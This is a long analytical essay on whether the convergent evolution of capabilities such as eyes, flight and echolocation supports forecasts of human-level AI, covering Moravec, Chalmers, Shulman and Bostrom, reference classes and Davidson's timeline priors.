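# Does the repeated evolution of rare, complex capabilities make human-level AI inevitable?

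## The argument from evolved capabilities to human-level AI

The evolutionary argument for human-level artificial intelligence is that engineers should be able to produce what natural selection has already produced. Flight is the usual example. Insects, pterosaurs (extinct flying reptiles), birds and bats each evolved flight separately, as the magazine Skeptic recounts, and humans then built aircraft that fly quite differently, with fixed wings and engines. Evolution has also produced intelligence, in humans and to a lesser degree in several other animals, so proponents argue that engineers should be able to produce it too. Some writers conclude only that human-level AI is possible, while others conclude that it is likely or even inevitable.

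Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an artificial system that matches or exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. It need not resemble a person. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) think such a system is unlikely to match humans exactly, because software already outperforms people in many fields. The argument from evolved capabilities to human-level AI goes back at least half a century.

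### The biology it relies on

Through natural selection, inherited differences that help organisms leave more offspring become more common over the generations. The process involves no planning, so it can favour a slightly better eye only for its present benefits, even if that eye could lead to a much better one a million years later.

A lineage is an ancestral population together with the populations descended from it. Any two lineages share a common ancestor if traced back far enough. Shulman and Bostrom describe the common ancestor of octopuses and humans as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses and humans both have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image onto a light-sensitive layer. Their common ancestor had no such eye, so the camera eye must have evolved at least twice. Biologists call the independent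 appearance of the same kind of capability in separate lineages convergent evolution. If the common ancestor had already had a camera eye, both species would have inherited it, and their eyes would count as one origin.

A major transition is a larger change, in how living things are organised or how they pass on information. The origin of multicellular life is the standard example. Transitions matter to the argument because much of later evolution depends on them. Brains, for instance, could not evolve until there were multicellular bodies.

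A capability can be both rare and repeated, because rarity depends on how many lineages have it and repetition on how many times it evolved. Echolocation is both, since most animals lack it but whales and bats evolved it separately. Every living bird has feathers, but feathers evolved only once, so ten thousand feathered species are still evidence of a single event. Judging whether a capability was a fluke therefore requires counting its origins, not the species that have it.

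### Three statements of the argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version of this argument while at Stanford, in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976). He noted that vertebrates and molluscs both include species he was willing to call intelligent, though both groups descend from something like a hydra with a simple net of nerves. The octopus brain forms a ring around the gullet and has no counterpart in vertebrate anatomy, yet Moravec describes a film in which an octopus, after long frustration, uncorks a fishbowl to get at the lobster inside. Birds gave him another case. Their ancestors parted from ours some 300 million years ago, and their more demanding forms of learning depend on forebrain regions that mammals lack. Moravec concluded that intelligence might be easier to build than people assumed, and that these examples "should give us great confidence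 that we can achieve the same in short order".

He also used flight to explain why AI had disappointed so far. Early aircraft failed because they lacked engine power, and he believed AI was failing because it lacked computing power.

In a revised version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) replaced "in short order" with a time span like that of other technological accomplishments. He also added the general principle that if a device is too difficult for our technology to build, we should not expect to find it in nature, and if we do find it in nature, designing an equally good one is not impossibly difficult. These two statements are logically equivalent, so the first does not support the second. Taken literally, the principle was also false when he wrote it, because living cells existed in nature and nobody in the 1970s could build one from raw chemicals.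 It is plausible only if "our technology" means technology at some unspecified later date, which leaves open how long the wait will be.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a note from the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objected almost at once. It shares Moravec's general optimism but doubts his conclusions. It argues that there was no guarantee the AI ideas of the day would yield human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. It adds that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution", so the fact that animals think with nerve nets does not show that machines must. This second point doesn't undermine Moravec's main inference and arguably supports it, since it gives engineers more routes than evolution had. The first point is more damaging, because an existing example of intelligence shows that a solution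 exists without showing what it is.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and the second is that if evolution could do it, we can do it too before long, by which he means within centuries. He concludes that human-level AI will exist before long, "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention. He supports the second premise by arguing that evolution produced intelligence without forethought, so beings with forethought should be able to do it much faster.

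Chalmers anticipated the objection that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate. As a clarification, he added to both premises that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", and he counted extraordinary luck among the things this wording excludes. The change makes the second premise easier to accept, but the first is no longer a plain fact of natural history, because a critic can accept that humans evolved, which is beyond serious dispute, and still deny that they did so without extraordinary luck. Chalmers claimed only a prima facie case.

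Shulman and Bostrom took the argument apart more thoroughly and found two arguments where earlier writers had seen one. The first, which they name the argument from problem difficulty, treats evolution as a test of how hard the problem is. In paraphrase:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence was not hard for evolution.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
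4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level AI before long.

"Not hard" here means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and that most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In the hard case, workable designs are so scarce that only one planet with life in 10<sup>1000</sup> ever produces human-level intelligence.

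Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise and are willing to grant the fourth. On the third, they observe that confidence in engineers must come from something other than evolution, and that anyone with enough of it would not need the evolutionary argument. They object mainly to the second premise. Intelligent observers will always find that evolution produced them, however unlikely that was, so the fact that humans evolved cannot by itself show that intelligence was easy to evolve.

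Their other version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, concerns one particular method. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that generates many variant solutions to a problem, keeps the better ones, varies those and repeats. This argument keeps the first two premises and adds that computers will soon be fast enough to recreate, on a human timescale, as much selection as our ancestors went through. If so, engineers could obtain human-level intelligence by rerunning the search, without understanding the result. Shulman and Bostrom doubted in 2012 that anyone could establish this extra premise about the amount of computation. Their first argument doesn't need it, but the link it draws between evolution and engineering is vaguer.

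### What repeated origins add

Chalmers's two premises do not require any kind of intelligence to have evolved more than once. Moravec's reasoning also relies on the fact that complex capabilities have evolved repeatedly. No published text seems to give a full argument from "rare but repeated" to human-level AI, so the following version is a reconstruction. Evolution has produced several rare and complex capabilities more than once, in separate lineages. What happened several times independently was not a fluke. Human-level intelligence is a capability of the same general kind, so its evolution was probably not a fluke either. The argument then moves from evolution to engineers, as before.

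The new premise is the one about flukes, and simple arithmetic shows its appeal. Suppose that a capability originates independently each time, and that a planet like Earth can expect λ origins over its whole history. When λ is small, the chance of at least one origin is about λ and the chance of at least two is about λ²/2. If λ is 0.001, these chances are about one in a thousand and one in two million. If λ is 3, the chance of at least two origins is about 80 per cent. A repeat is therefore very hard to explain as luck. The calculation fails if the lineages were not independent, for instance because both inherited a crucial component from their common ancestor.

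Several authors come near this version without adopting it. In his lecture slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman lists human-level intelligence with sonar, photosynthesis and flight as things that evolved on Earth. He imagines a naive engineer who supposes that AI and sonar must be about equally difficult, and replies that the inference is sensible for sonar but suspect for intelligence. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, also uses the history of life as a guide to building intelligent machines, but he judges difficulty by how long a capability took to appear, not by how often it evolved. Multicellular life took much longer to appear than single-celled life, so he suspects that a simulated evolution with few built-in assumptions would have trouble reaching it. On human-like intelligence, he admits to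 reasoning from "a sample size of one". *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats convergence as a research method and makes no forecast. It recommends that artificial agents face the problems that animals face if their abilities are to converge on those of animals.

The word "inevitable" comes mostly from biology. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris argues that convergence is visible at every major step in the history of life, from early cells to toolmaking. According to a University of Cambridge article, he believes extraterrestrials would also have the features that evolution produced on Earth. A summary of one of his lectures at the University of Edinburgh describes evolution as having "an eerie predictability". His subject is the evolution of minds, and he does not discuss machines.

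Among recent texts, *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) comes closest to addressing the question about AI directly. It notes that ingredients of intelligence such as modularity and error-correcting feedback appear repeatedly in natural systems, and suggests that the step to programmable computers may be favoured too. But it describes the details of the actual route on Earth as highly contingent, with dependencies including one primate lineage, symbolic language, the industrial revolution and semiconductor physics. Its position is therefore weaker than the claim that repeated evolution makes human-level AI inevitable.

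The reconstructed argument has an obvious gap because human-level intelligence is not one of the capabilities that evolved repeatedly. Shulman and Bostrom, who are sympathetic to the evidence from convergence, acknowledge that there are no examples of robustly human-level capabilities evolving convergently. *Does evolutionary convergence prove God* (2011), a reply to Conway Morris, argues that human mental complexity evolved only once, like the elephant's trunk, and that nobody thinks the trunk was inevitable. *Evolution tells us we might be the only intelligent life* (The Conversation, 2019) adds the complex cell, sex and photosynthesis to the list of things that evolved once. Photosynthesis is also on the naive engineer's list with sonar and flight, which shows how easy it is to group capabilities that evolved once with those that evolved several times.

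A defender can try to extend the argument to human-level intelligence in two ways. One is to generalise from flight, eyes and echolocation to complex capabilities in general, and to count human-level intelligence among them. The other is to look only at minds. Patton, writing in *Scientific American Mind*, reports that complex brains and sophisticated cognition evolved several times, in molluscs, in bony fishes, in sharks and rays, and in reptiles and birds. If so, much of the development from worm to human intelligence happened more than once, and only the last stage happened once. The second approach seems stronger because it compares minds with minds, but human-level AI depends on that last stage. Moravec described "several examples of intelligence" because he counted animals such as octopuses and crows as intelligent, and because he believed, partly because of anecdotes, that dolphins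 equal humans at many kinds of problem solving.

### Possible, feasible, likely, inevitable

Writers on this subject tend to conflate four conclusions of very different strength. Each conclusion in the table requires the ones above it plus another premise.

| Conclusion | Meaning | Added premise |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Some artificial system could match humans | Human intelligence comes from ordinary physical causes, which an artificial system could reproduce |
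| Feasible | Engineers could build such a system with knowledge and resources within their reach | Human intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, and what was not hard for evolution is not extremely hard for engineers |
| Likely by some date | Engineers will probably have built it by then | People keep trying, nothing stops them, and progress is fast enough |
| Inevitable | Every realistic future contains it | No disaster, decision or lack of interest could prevent it |

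A single case of evolved intelligence is enough to show that human-level AI is possible, and further cases add almost nothing to that conclusion. Repeated evolution helps show whether human-level AI is feasible, because it is evidence about how hard the evolutionary search was. It is not evidence about research budgets or political decisions, so it supports the claim that human-level AI is likely only by supporting the claim that it is feasible. Showing that human-level AI is inevitable would require evidence from outside biology.

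Even careful writers can slip from treating human-level AI as probable to treating it as certain. In the argument from problem difficulty, as Shulman and Bostrom present it, the fourth premise is that engineers will *probably* succeed, but the conclusion is that they *will*. Chalmers is more guarded. He allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive and makes an exception for "defeaters" that could prevent it. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, which is far from inevitable.

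Human-level AI could be feasible even if the argument fails. Shulman treats evolution as setting an upper bound on difficulty, and he lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are relatively hard for evolution but relatively easy for a modern civilisation. Intelligence could be another, in which case engineers might build it even if its evolution was a fluke. Evidence that they will would then have to come from engineering.

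Judging the argument requires answering seven questions. Their order matters because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones irrelevant.

1. With which past cases should human-level AI be compared: with flight and eyes, or with the complex cell and human language?
2. How many times did those capabilities really arise independently, and how much had the lineages already inherited from a common ancestor?
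3. What remains of the evidence after allowing for the fact that only a planet where intelligence evolved has anyone on it to ask?
4. Is intelligence irreducibly complex, meaning that it stops working on the loss of any one part, and would that put it beyond gradual evolution?
5. Did human intelligence require so many separate traits to coincide that it was extremely improbable, as the constellation objection claims?
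6. If evolving intelligence was not hard, does it follow that building it is not extremely hard?
7. If engineers can build it, what more would make it likely, and could anything make it inevitable?

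## Choosing what to compare human-level AI with

People often estimate the chance of something new by asking how often similar things have happened before. Human-level AI can be described as a capability that evolved, an ambitious research goal, or a natural function that engineers want to copy. Each description places it in a different group of past cases, or comparison class, and the success rate differs between groups. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

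The logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis. He should stay away if we judge by the first figure but go if we judge by the second, and both figures are correct.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that would be English tuberculosis patients in Madeira, if reliable records of them exist. The advice is less useful for human-level AI, which is the only member of its narrowest class. The larger classes that include it are broad and overlap, as Smith's do.

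Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that changing what "probability" means, for instance from a frequency to a degree of belief, doesn't avoid the reference class problem. Versions of every leading interpretation of probability face it, and the versions that avoid it leave it unclear why anyone should use probabilities to guide decisions. He thinks philosophers can stop looking for *the* probability of an event, because a probability is always relative to some condition. But he concedes that a person who has to act must still choose which condition to use.

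### Six candidate classes

Four of the candidates come from biology and bear on whether intelligence was hard to evolve. The other two are about what people have built or discovered.

One option is to compare human-level AI with **all complex evolved capabilities**. This class is large, and we can use it without first deciding whether intelligence is more like flight or more like the complex cell. But it groups things as different as wings and immune systems, and biologists have no agreed threshold for "complex".

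One option is to compare human-level AI only with capabilities that evolved more than once, such as flight and camera eyes. Luck is a poor explanation for these capabilities. But human-level intelligence is not known to have evolved twice, so including it in this group assumes the argument's conclusion.

One option is to compare human-level AI only with capabilities that evolved once. Counted by origins, human-level intelligence belongs in this class, along with the complex cell and human language. Sceptics tend to prefer this class, but a single origin does not prove that a step was hard. An easy step may have happened only once because the first lineage to take it left no room for a second. Other capabilities, such as the elephant's trunk, may have evolved only once because few animals would benefit from them.

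The **major transitions** in evolution are a natural class to put human intelligence in. Biologists often count human language among them because it created a new way of passing on information. However, the class has few members, and biologists chose them in hindsight for the size of their consequences rather than their difficulty. It also mixes steps that happened many times, such as multicellularity, with steps that happened once.

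One possible comparison class is **evolved functions that engineers have tried to reproduce**. Success in this class means that people built something that does the job, which is much closer to the question about AI. The class can also include failed attempts. But engineers tend to attempt what already looks tractable, and what counts as reproducing a function is open to interpretation, since an aircraft flies faster than any bird but cannot feed itself, heal or lay eggs.

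Human-level AI can be compared with ambitious research goals in general. It plainly belongs in this class, and the class reflects factors that biology cannot, such as how long people persist with a hard problem. But using this class means giving up the evidence from evolution, so anyone who relies on it is no longer making the evolutionary argument.

### The missing failures

A list of evolved capabilities contains only successes, which is the main flaw in any attempt to estimate a success rate from it. Every capability on the list, including flight, is there because it evolved, so the success rate is 100 per cent however hard the capabilities were to evolve. Restricting the list to capabilities that evolved repeatedly doesn't help, because that only selects the most successful ones.

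A proper list would also include functions that are physically possible but never evolved. Two candidates are large wheels that turn freely on an axle and communication by radio. Bacteria swim by spinning a filament with a microscopic rotary motor, but no known animal rolls on wheels. Some fish communicate through electric fields, though no known organism signals by radio.

Whether these are failures depends on why they are absent. Animals may lack wheels because a wheel is not much use without flat, hard ground, so most animals would have gained nothing from the early stages of one. In that case there was no selection for wheels, and their absence is no evidence about how well natural selection finds solutions. Another possible explanation is that a large living wheel would need some way to supply its tissue across a joint that never stops turning. If wheels would have been useful but selection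 could not produce them for this reason, their absence belongs on the list of failures.

Counting is even harder, because people can always imagine more functions that never evolved. The ones that come to mind are mostly human inventions, such as Shulman's examples of fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission. A list of these would wrongly suggest that engineers succeed at everything evolution misses, because functions that neither has achieved are hard to think of.

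One way to limit this is to use physics to list the possibilities before checking which of them evolved. Suppose the list is the ways one organism could signal to another at a distance: light, sound, ground vibrations, airborne chemicals, electric fields and radio. Evolution has used five of the six, all but radio, so the count includes a failure. But the result depends on how the list is divided, since splitting radio into long wave, short wave and microwave changes it to five of eight. Nobody has a comparable list for minds, because no theory lists the cognitive capabilities that a nervous system could have had.

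### How finely to describe intelligence

Whether the capability evolved repeatedly or only once depends on how narrowly it is defined. The ability to solve new problems arose separately in crows and octopuses, among others, which makes it comparable to flight. But cumulative technological culture, in which each generation improves on the tools and knowledge of the last, eventually enough to build a radio telescope, arose only once, like the complex cell.

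Neither description is false. Every capability is unique when described in enough detail, but nearly all become common as the description gets broader. Powered flight, for example, evolved four times, but flight with feathers evolved once. So proponents and sceptics can always find a description of intelligence that supports their view of whether it evolved repeatedly.

By definition, human-level AI has to match people at tasks that include science, law and engineering, which no crow or octopus does. "Problem-solving" is therefore too broad a description of the ability to compare it with. "Cumulative technological culture" may be too specific, because it describes something that whole populations do over many generations. Engineers do not need to build a machine that would invent writing and mathematics from nothing, since the machine can learn from a culture that already has them. The right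 description is between the two, roughly one person's ability to learn from a culture and add to it. Whether any other animal has come close to that ability is a much narrower question than whether other animals are clever.

### A calculation with Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession shows how much these choices matter. Suppose that every case in a class has the same unknown chance of success, and that before seeing any cases one regards every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the probability that the next case succeeds is

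(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

This is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no cases, the estimate is one half, and with only a few cases it stays close to that.

This example uses an invented list of 15 evolved functions that engineers have tried to reproduce. Twelve count as successes: flight, underwater swimming, jet propulsion (as in squid), forming images, echolocation, hearing, sensing heat, sensing magnetic fields, producing light, giving electric shocks, pumping blood and filtering blood. The other three count as failures: making a living cell from raw chemicals, regrowing a lost limb, and making a machine that copies itself completely from raw materials. The rule gives 13/17, or 0.76.

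The comparison could instead use four capabilities that each evolved only once: the complex cell, photosynthesis, the feather and human language. If engineers have reproduced only language, in programs that converse fluently, the rule gives 2/6, or 0.33.

Both lists are illustrations, and a reader could dispute almost every entry. The table shows what a few such disputes do to the result.

| List | Successes | Estimate |
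|---|---|---|
| Functions engineers have tried to reproduce | 12 of 15 | 0.76 |
| The same, leaving out the three failures | 12 of 12 | 0.93 |
| The same 15, with the five senses merged into one entry | 8 of 11 | 0.69 |
| Single-origin capabilities | 1 of 4 | 0.33 |
| The same, counting solar panels as photosynthesis | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| The same four, without language | 0 of 3 | 0.20 |

Leaving out language is reasonable because language is part of the human-level cognition that the calculation is supposed to predict. Counting solar panels is also reasonable if the function is "capturing energy from sunlight", but not if it is "making sugar from air and water". Depending on these two decisions alone, the estimate ranges from 0.20 to 0.50.

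The longer list is less steady than it looks, because microphones, sonar and heat cameras all depend on electronics and so are not independent tests of what engineers can do. When the list contains no failures, the estimate depends only on its length. Twelve successes out of twelve give 0.93 and a hundred out of a hundred give 0.99, and a determined author can always think of more successes. The 0.76 is also only the chance that people succeed at some point, and it would be the same if the successes had taken ten years or a thousand.

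### Davidson's forecast from comparison classes

Forecasting when human-level AI will arrive requires a reference class that records how long things took. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, attempted such a forecast for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asked what someone should expect if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun. Each year this person learns only how much work and computing power has gone into the field, and that nobody has yet built AGI.

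Davidson first applied Laplace's rule, treating each year as a trial. By 2020 there had been 64 trials and no successes, so the chance for the next year was 1/66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 came to about 20 per cent. He then rejected this figure because the same rule implies that in 1956 there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten, which is absurd for an ambitious research project. That initial optimism still makes the estimate too high after 64 failures.

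His remedy was to replace the starting value of one half with something lower. If the chance in the first year was 1/*N*, then in his preferred version the chance after *n* failed years is

1 / (*N* + *n*).

With *N* at 300, the 64 failures lower the yearly chance of success only from 1/300 to 1/364. Decades without success are unsurprising if one expected the task to take centuries. The starting value therefore matters far more than the failures. Davidson took it from four comparison classes.

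| Comparison class | Chance of success in the first year | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3000; cautiously 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most informative |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| High-impact technology that some field was trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | Weakly informative |
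| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

None of the four classes consists of evolved capabilities. The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. The class he considered most relevant has weaker data. He combined the four by judgment and chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. The central value gives about a 4 per cent chance of AGI by 2036.

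He also tried measuring effort in researchers' working years or in computing power instead of calendar years. Both were growing fast, so the years to 2036 would contain more trials, and the central estimates rose to 8 per cent using researchers' working years and 15 per cent using computing power. He combined these approaches, with a starting probability of 10 per cent that AGI is impossible, and estimated the overall chance of AGI at about 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. He considered anything from 1 to 18 per cent plausible for 2036.

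To support his preferred class, Davidson listed 11 scientific and technological achievements, with a median completion time of 75 years. Missing failures are a problem here too, because all 11 succeeded. He acknowledged this selection bias and tried to allow for it in the cautious estimate, but without a list of failures the size of the correction is a guess. His reviewers suggested other classes, including very hard ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. People have since flown to the Moon, so that class includes at least one success. Davidson did not work out what starting value it would give.

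A reader's comment on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines*, Davidson's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the same method should apply to other technologies in these classes, such as mind reading or highly accurate ten-year forecasts. This is a fair check on any comparison class. If a class implies that a dozen revolutionary technologies are due within a decade, something is wrong with it. Davidson tried to make this check with his third class, though he put little trust in its numbers.

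Another reader, commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a visual guide to the report, objected that it made no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial" at building AGI, and called the resulting prior useless. Davidson agreed that research is not literally a series of identical trials, but argued that other reasonable models would change the answer by less than a factor of two. The starting value has a much larger effect. Raising it from 1/3000 to 1/50 increases the chance of AGI by 2036 from about 0.5 to 12 per cent. If Davidson is right, the reader's objection matters less than the reference class problem.

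Davidson presented his figures as degrees of belief, but this does not solve the problem of choosing a comparison either. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that the difficulty in judging a single case is deciding which objective facts should constrain a belief, and that calling the number a belief does not settle which facts those are.

The method's biggest limitation is that it deliberately ignores how capable AI systems are and how quickly they are improving. Davidson acknowledged that some people would consider this the most important evidence available. He meant the result as a starting point for others to update, and forecasters have since relied mainly on the evidence he left out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that mostly uses expert surveys, prediction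 markets and models based on computing power. By early 2026, the markets and computing models had central estimates in the 2030s. The latest large expert survey that the paper cites had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, 13 years earlier than the previous survey's median.

These dates are much earlier than Davidson's 20 per cent chance by 2100 would suggest, but they do not refute his estimate, because they are based on evidence he set aside. They show that a comparison class matters little once direct evidence is available. Sarma and colleagues also note that the field has no resolved forecasts to check its methods against, so nobody can yet say which approach predicts best.

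### Tests for a comparison class

No reference class is uniquely correct, so the aim is to find ones that are good enough to use. Four tests rule out most of the bad ones.

**Did someone choose the class before knowing the outcomes?** The classes of repeated-origin and single-origin capabilities both fail this test, because membership depends on how often a capability evolved, which is what is in dispute. A good way to pass is to take the list of members from an old document, such as the goals that a funding agency or scientific society published in 1960. Its writers could not have known which goals people would reach.

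**Does the comparison include failures?** The old document also helps here because it includes the goals that people later abandoned. For evolved capabilities, the nearest equivalent is a list of the options physics allows, such as the one for signalling. This approach works for senses and movement but not for minds.

A comparison class is more relevant if its members come about in the same way as human-level AI would. Natural selection produced wings and eyes, so they are relevant to whether selection would readily produce intelligence. They are less relevant to whether researchers can, because researchers can plan ahead and borrow designs. People work on mathematical conjectures deliberately, as they do on AI, but they don't have to build anything to resolve them.

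Reclassifying each doubtful entry and recalculating shows how sensitive the estimate is to small changes in definition. An estimate that ranges from 0.20 to 0.50 when two entries change should be reported as that range, or not at all.

Evolved functions that engineers have tried to reproduce do best on these tests, provided that the list comes from records of what people attempted rather than memories of what worked. Even then, the result can depend heavily on how "reproduce" is defined. The purely biological classes cannot provide a success rate because they don't include failures. They can still provide the number of times a given capability arose independently, which is evidence about the role of luck even when nobody knows how many other capabilities never arose.

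## Counting how often complex capabilities evolved independently

To count independent origins, biologists must work out whether long-extinct common ancestors already had a capability, which can be difficult. For example, most fruit bats do not echolocate, but most other bats do. Either the first bats echolocated and fruit bats lost the ability, or two groups of bats gained it separately.

Published counts of independent origins range from one to dozens, depending on the capability. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, give perhaps 40 for eyes that form an image. Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026), in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, give dozens for multicellularity. The Scientist's *Life Ascending* gives one each for oxygen-producing photosynthesis and for the eukaryotic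 cell, the complex cell with a nucleus that makes up all animals, plants and fungi. Mussini (2023), in *Children of time*, treats language as unique to humans.

The other figures in the table are standard textbook ones. C4 photosynthesis concentrates carbon dioxide inside the leaf, which helps maize and sugar cane grow in hot, bright places. Eusocial animals, such as ants and termites, live in colonies where most members raise the offspring of a few.

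| Capability | Independent origins | Source or reason for the range |
|---|---|---|
| C4 photosynthesis | More than 60 | Textbook figure |
| Eyes | 1 to 65 | Depends on whether one counts organs or the genes behind them |
| Multicellularity | Dozens | Burnetti and colleagues; some biologists count the animal version as a single origin |
| Eusociality | A dozen or more | Textbook figure; depends on how strictly the colony divides its labour |
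| Powered flight | 4 | Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats |
| Echolocation | 2 or 3, plus several simpler forms | Toothed whales, and bats once or twice; some cave birds and shrews use simple clicks |
| Eukaryotic cell | 1 | The Scientist; extinct parallels are possible |
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | 1 | The Scientist |
| Human language | 1 | Mussini; nobody knows whether Neanderthals had it |

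### Eyes and their shared machinery

Estimates for eyes vary widely because biologists disagree about what counts as an origin. In 1977 Salvini-Plawen and Mayr concluded that photoreceptors had evolved 40 to 65 times, essentially from scratch. A photoreceptor can be any light-sensing structure, so their total is not a count of image-forming eyes. *The new biology* describes their survey as typical of a time when biologists emphasised selection and paid less attention to ancestry.

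That view became hard to maintain in the 1990s, when geneticists found that mutations in corresponding genes cause similar eye defects in fruit flies, mice and humans. The gene is called *Pax-6* in vertebrates and *eyeless* in flies, and several other animal groups also use it to build eyes. These animals also share opsins, the proteins in light-absorbing pigments. Gehring and Ikeo argued from *Pax-6* that the eyes of nearly all animals with a left and a right side have a single origin. *Ciliary photoreceptors in the cerebral eyes of a protostome larva* reports that critics think this argument oversimplifies the gene's role.

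Both counts are defensible because the parts of an eye evolved at different times. Nilsson (2009), in *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour*, identifies four innovations that led to efficient eyes: a good light-absorbing pigment, a dark screen that reveals the direction of light, folded membranes that hold more pigment, and optics that focus an image. Octopuses and humans inherited opsins, the pigment's proteins, from a common ancestor but evolved lenses separately, so their camera eyes count as one origin of the pigment and two origins of focusing optics.

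The repeated evolution of eyes shows that eyes evolve easily once a working light-sensitive cell exists, but it is no evidence about how hard it was for that cell to evolve. Similarly, every animal on the list inherited the eukaryotic cell, so the capabilities they evolved independently are no evidence about how hard it was for the eukaryotic cell to evolve.

A lineage's history can also determine which version of a capability it evolves. Quanta Magazine's *Mollusk Eyes Reveal How Future Evolution Depends on the Past* (2024) describes a rare natural example in chitons, armoured molluscs that live on seashore rocks. Chitons evolved sight repeatedly, but an early fork in their history determined which kinds of visual system they could evolve later.

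### Innovations that seem to have happened once

Shared machinery can make one origin look like many. Vermeij (2006) argued in *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations* that extinction can also hide repeated origins, so that an innovation looks unique. He compared 23 innovations that biologists thought were unique, including the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, with 55 that had evolved repeatedly. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, most of the supposedly unique ones, though not language, were more than half a billion years old. The repeated ones tended to be younger.

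Vermeij suspected that the difference lay in the surviving evidence. Many repeated innovations occur in very small groups. He studied innovations such as the labral tooth, which some marine snails use to attack prey. According to Mills and colleagues, he found that 50 to 75 per cent of the groups that evolved such an innovation and have a fossil record contain five species or fewer. A group that small can easily die out and leave nothing behind. Genetic evidence fades too, because mutations accumulate. If two closely related lineages evolved the same innovation long ago, biologists may no longer be able to tell the two origins apart.

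Mills and colleagues give a good example of an innovation that is no longer considered unique. Plant and algal cells contain plastids, which carry out photosynthesis and descend from bacteria that an ancestral cell took in more than a billion years ago. Biologists long treated this as a single event. But an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, acquired its own photosynthetic bacteria only 90 to 140 million years ago, and some biologists now regard them as a second kind of plastid. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If these species had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about the second origin.

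The amoeba shows that separate origins can be lost, but not that any particular ancient innovation had other origins that were lost. Vermeij's explanation is also weakest for human language, the item on his list that matters most for AI, because language is recent and there has been little time for evidence of separate origins to disappear. Extinct relatives such as Neanderthals may have had language, but they inherited most of what they needed for it from the ancestors they shared with modern humans, so they would hardly be an independent case.

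Some biologists also think that convergence really is rarer between distant relatives. *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation* argues that such lineages start from different bodies and accumulate different chance mutations, so the same pressures are less likely to produce the same result. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* cites evidence that lineages reuse the same genes less often the longer ago they separated. This evidence covers only the reuse of genes, and two lineages can reach the same function with different genes.

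Vermeij's later work does not fit easily with his explanation. UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks has Declined* describes 96 traits, catalogued by Vermeij and Tracy Thomson, that arose only in molluscs. Forty-six appeared in the group's first 96 million years, about one every 2 million years, and the other 50 appeared over the next 444 million, about one every 9 million. Vermeij now describes the earliest stages of such histories as full of unique events, with repetition coming later. If that holds for life as a whole, some ancient innovations that look unique did evolve only once.

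Burnetti and colleagues explain low counts differently, arguing that the first lineage to succeed can prevent others from following. They studied phototrophy, the use of light for energy, which evolved only twice. One system uses chlorophyll and includes oxygen-producing photosynthesis, while the other uses retinal, a simpler pigment. In their model, chlorophyll systems get more energy out of scarce light, and retinal systems get more out of each unit of protein in bright light. Because the two cover the whole range of light levels, a third system would start out less efficient than the existing ones and lose to them. Nobody has observed a third system fail, so the explanation rests on the model. If the explanation is correct, an innovation can be fairly easy to evolve and still appear only twice.

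### From a count to a probability

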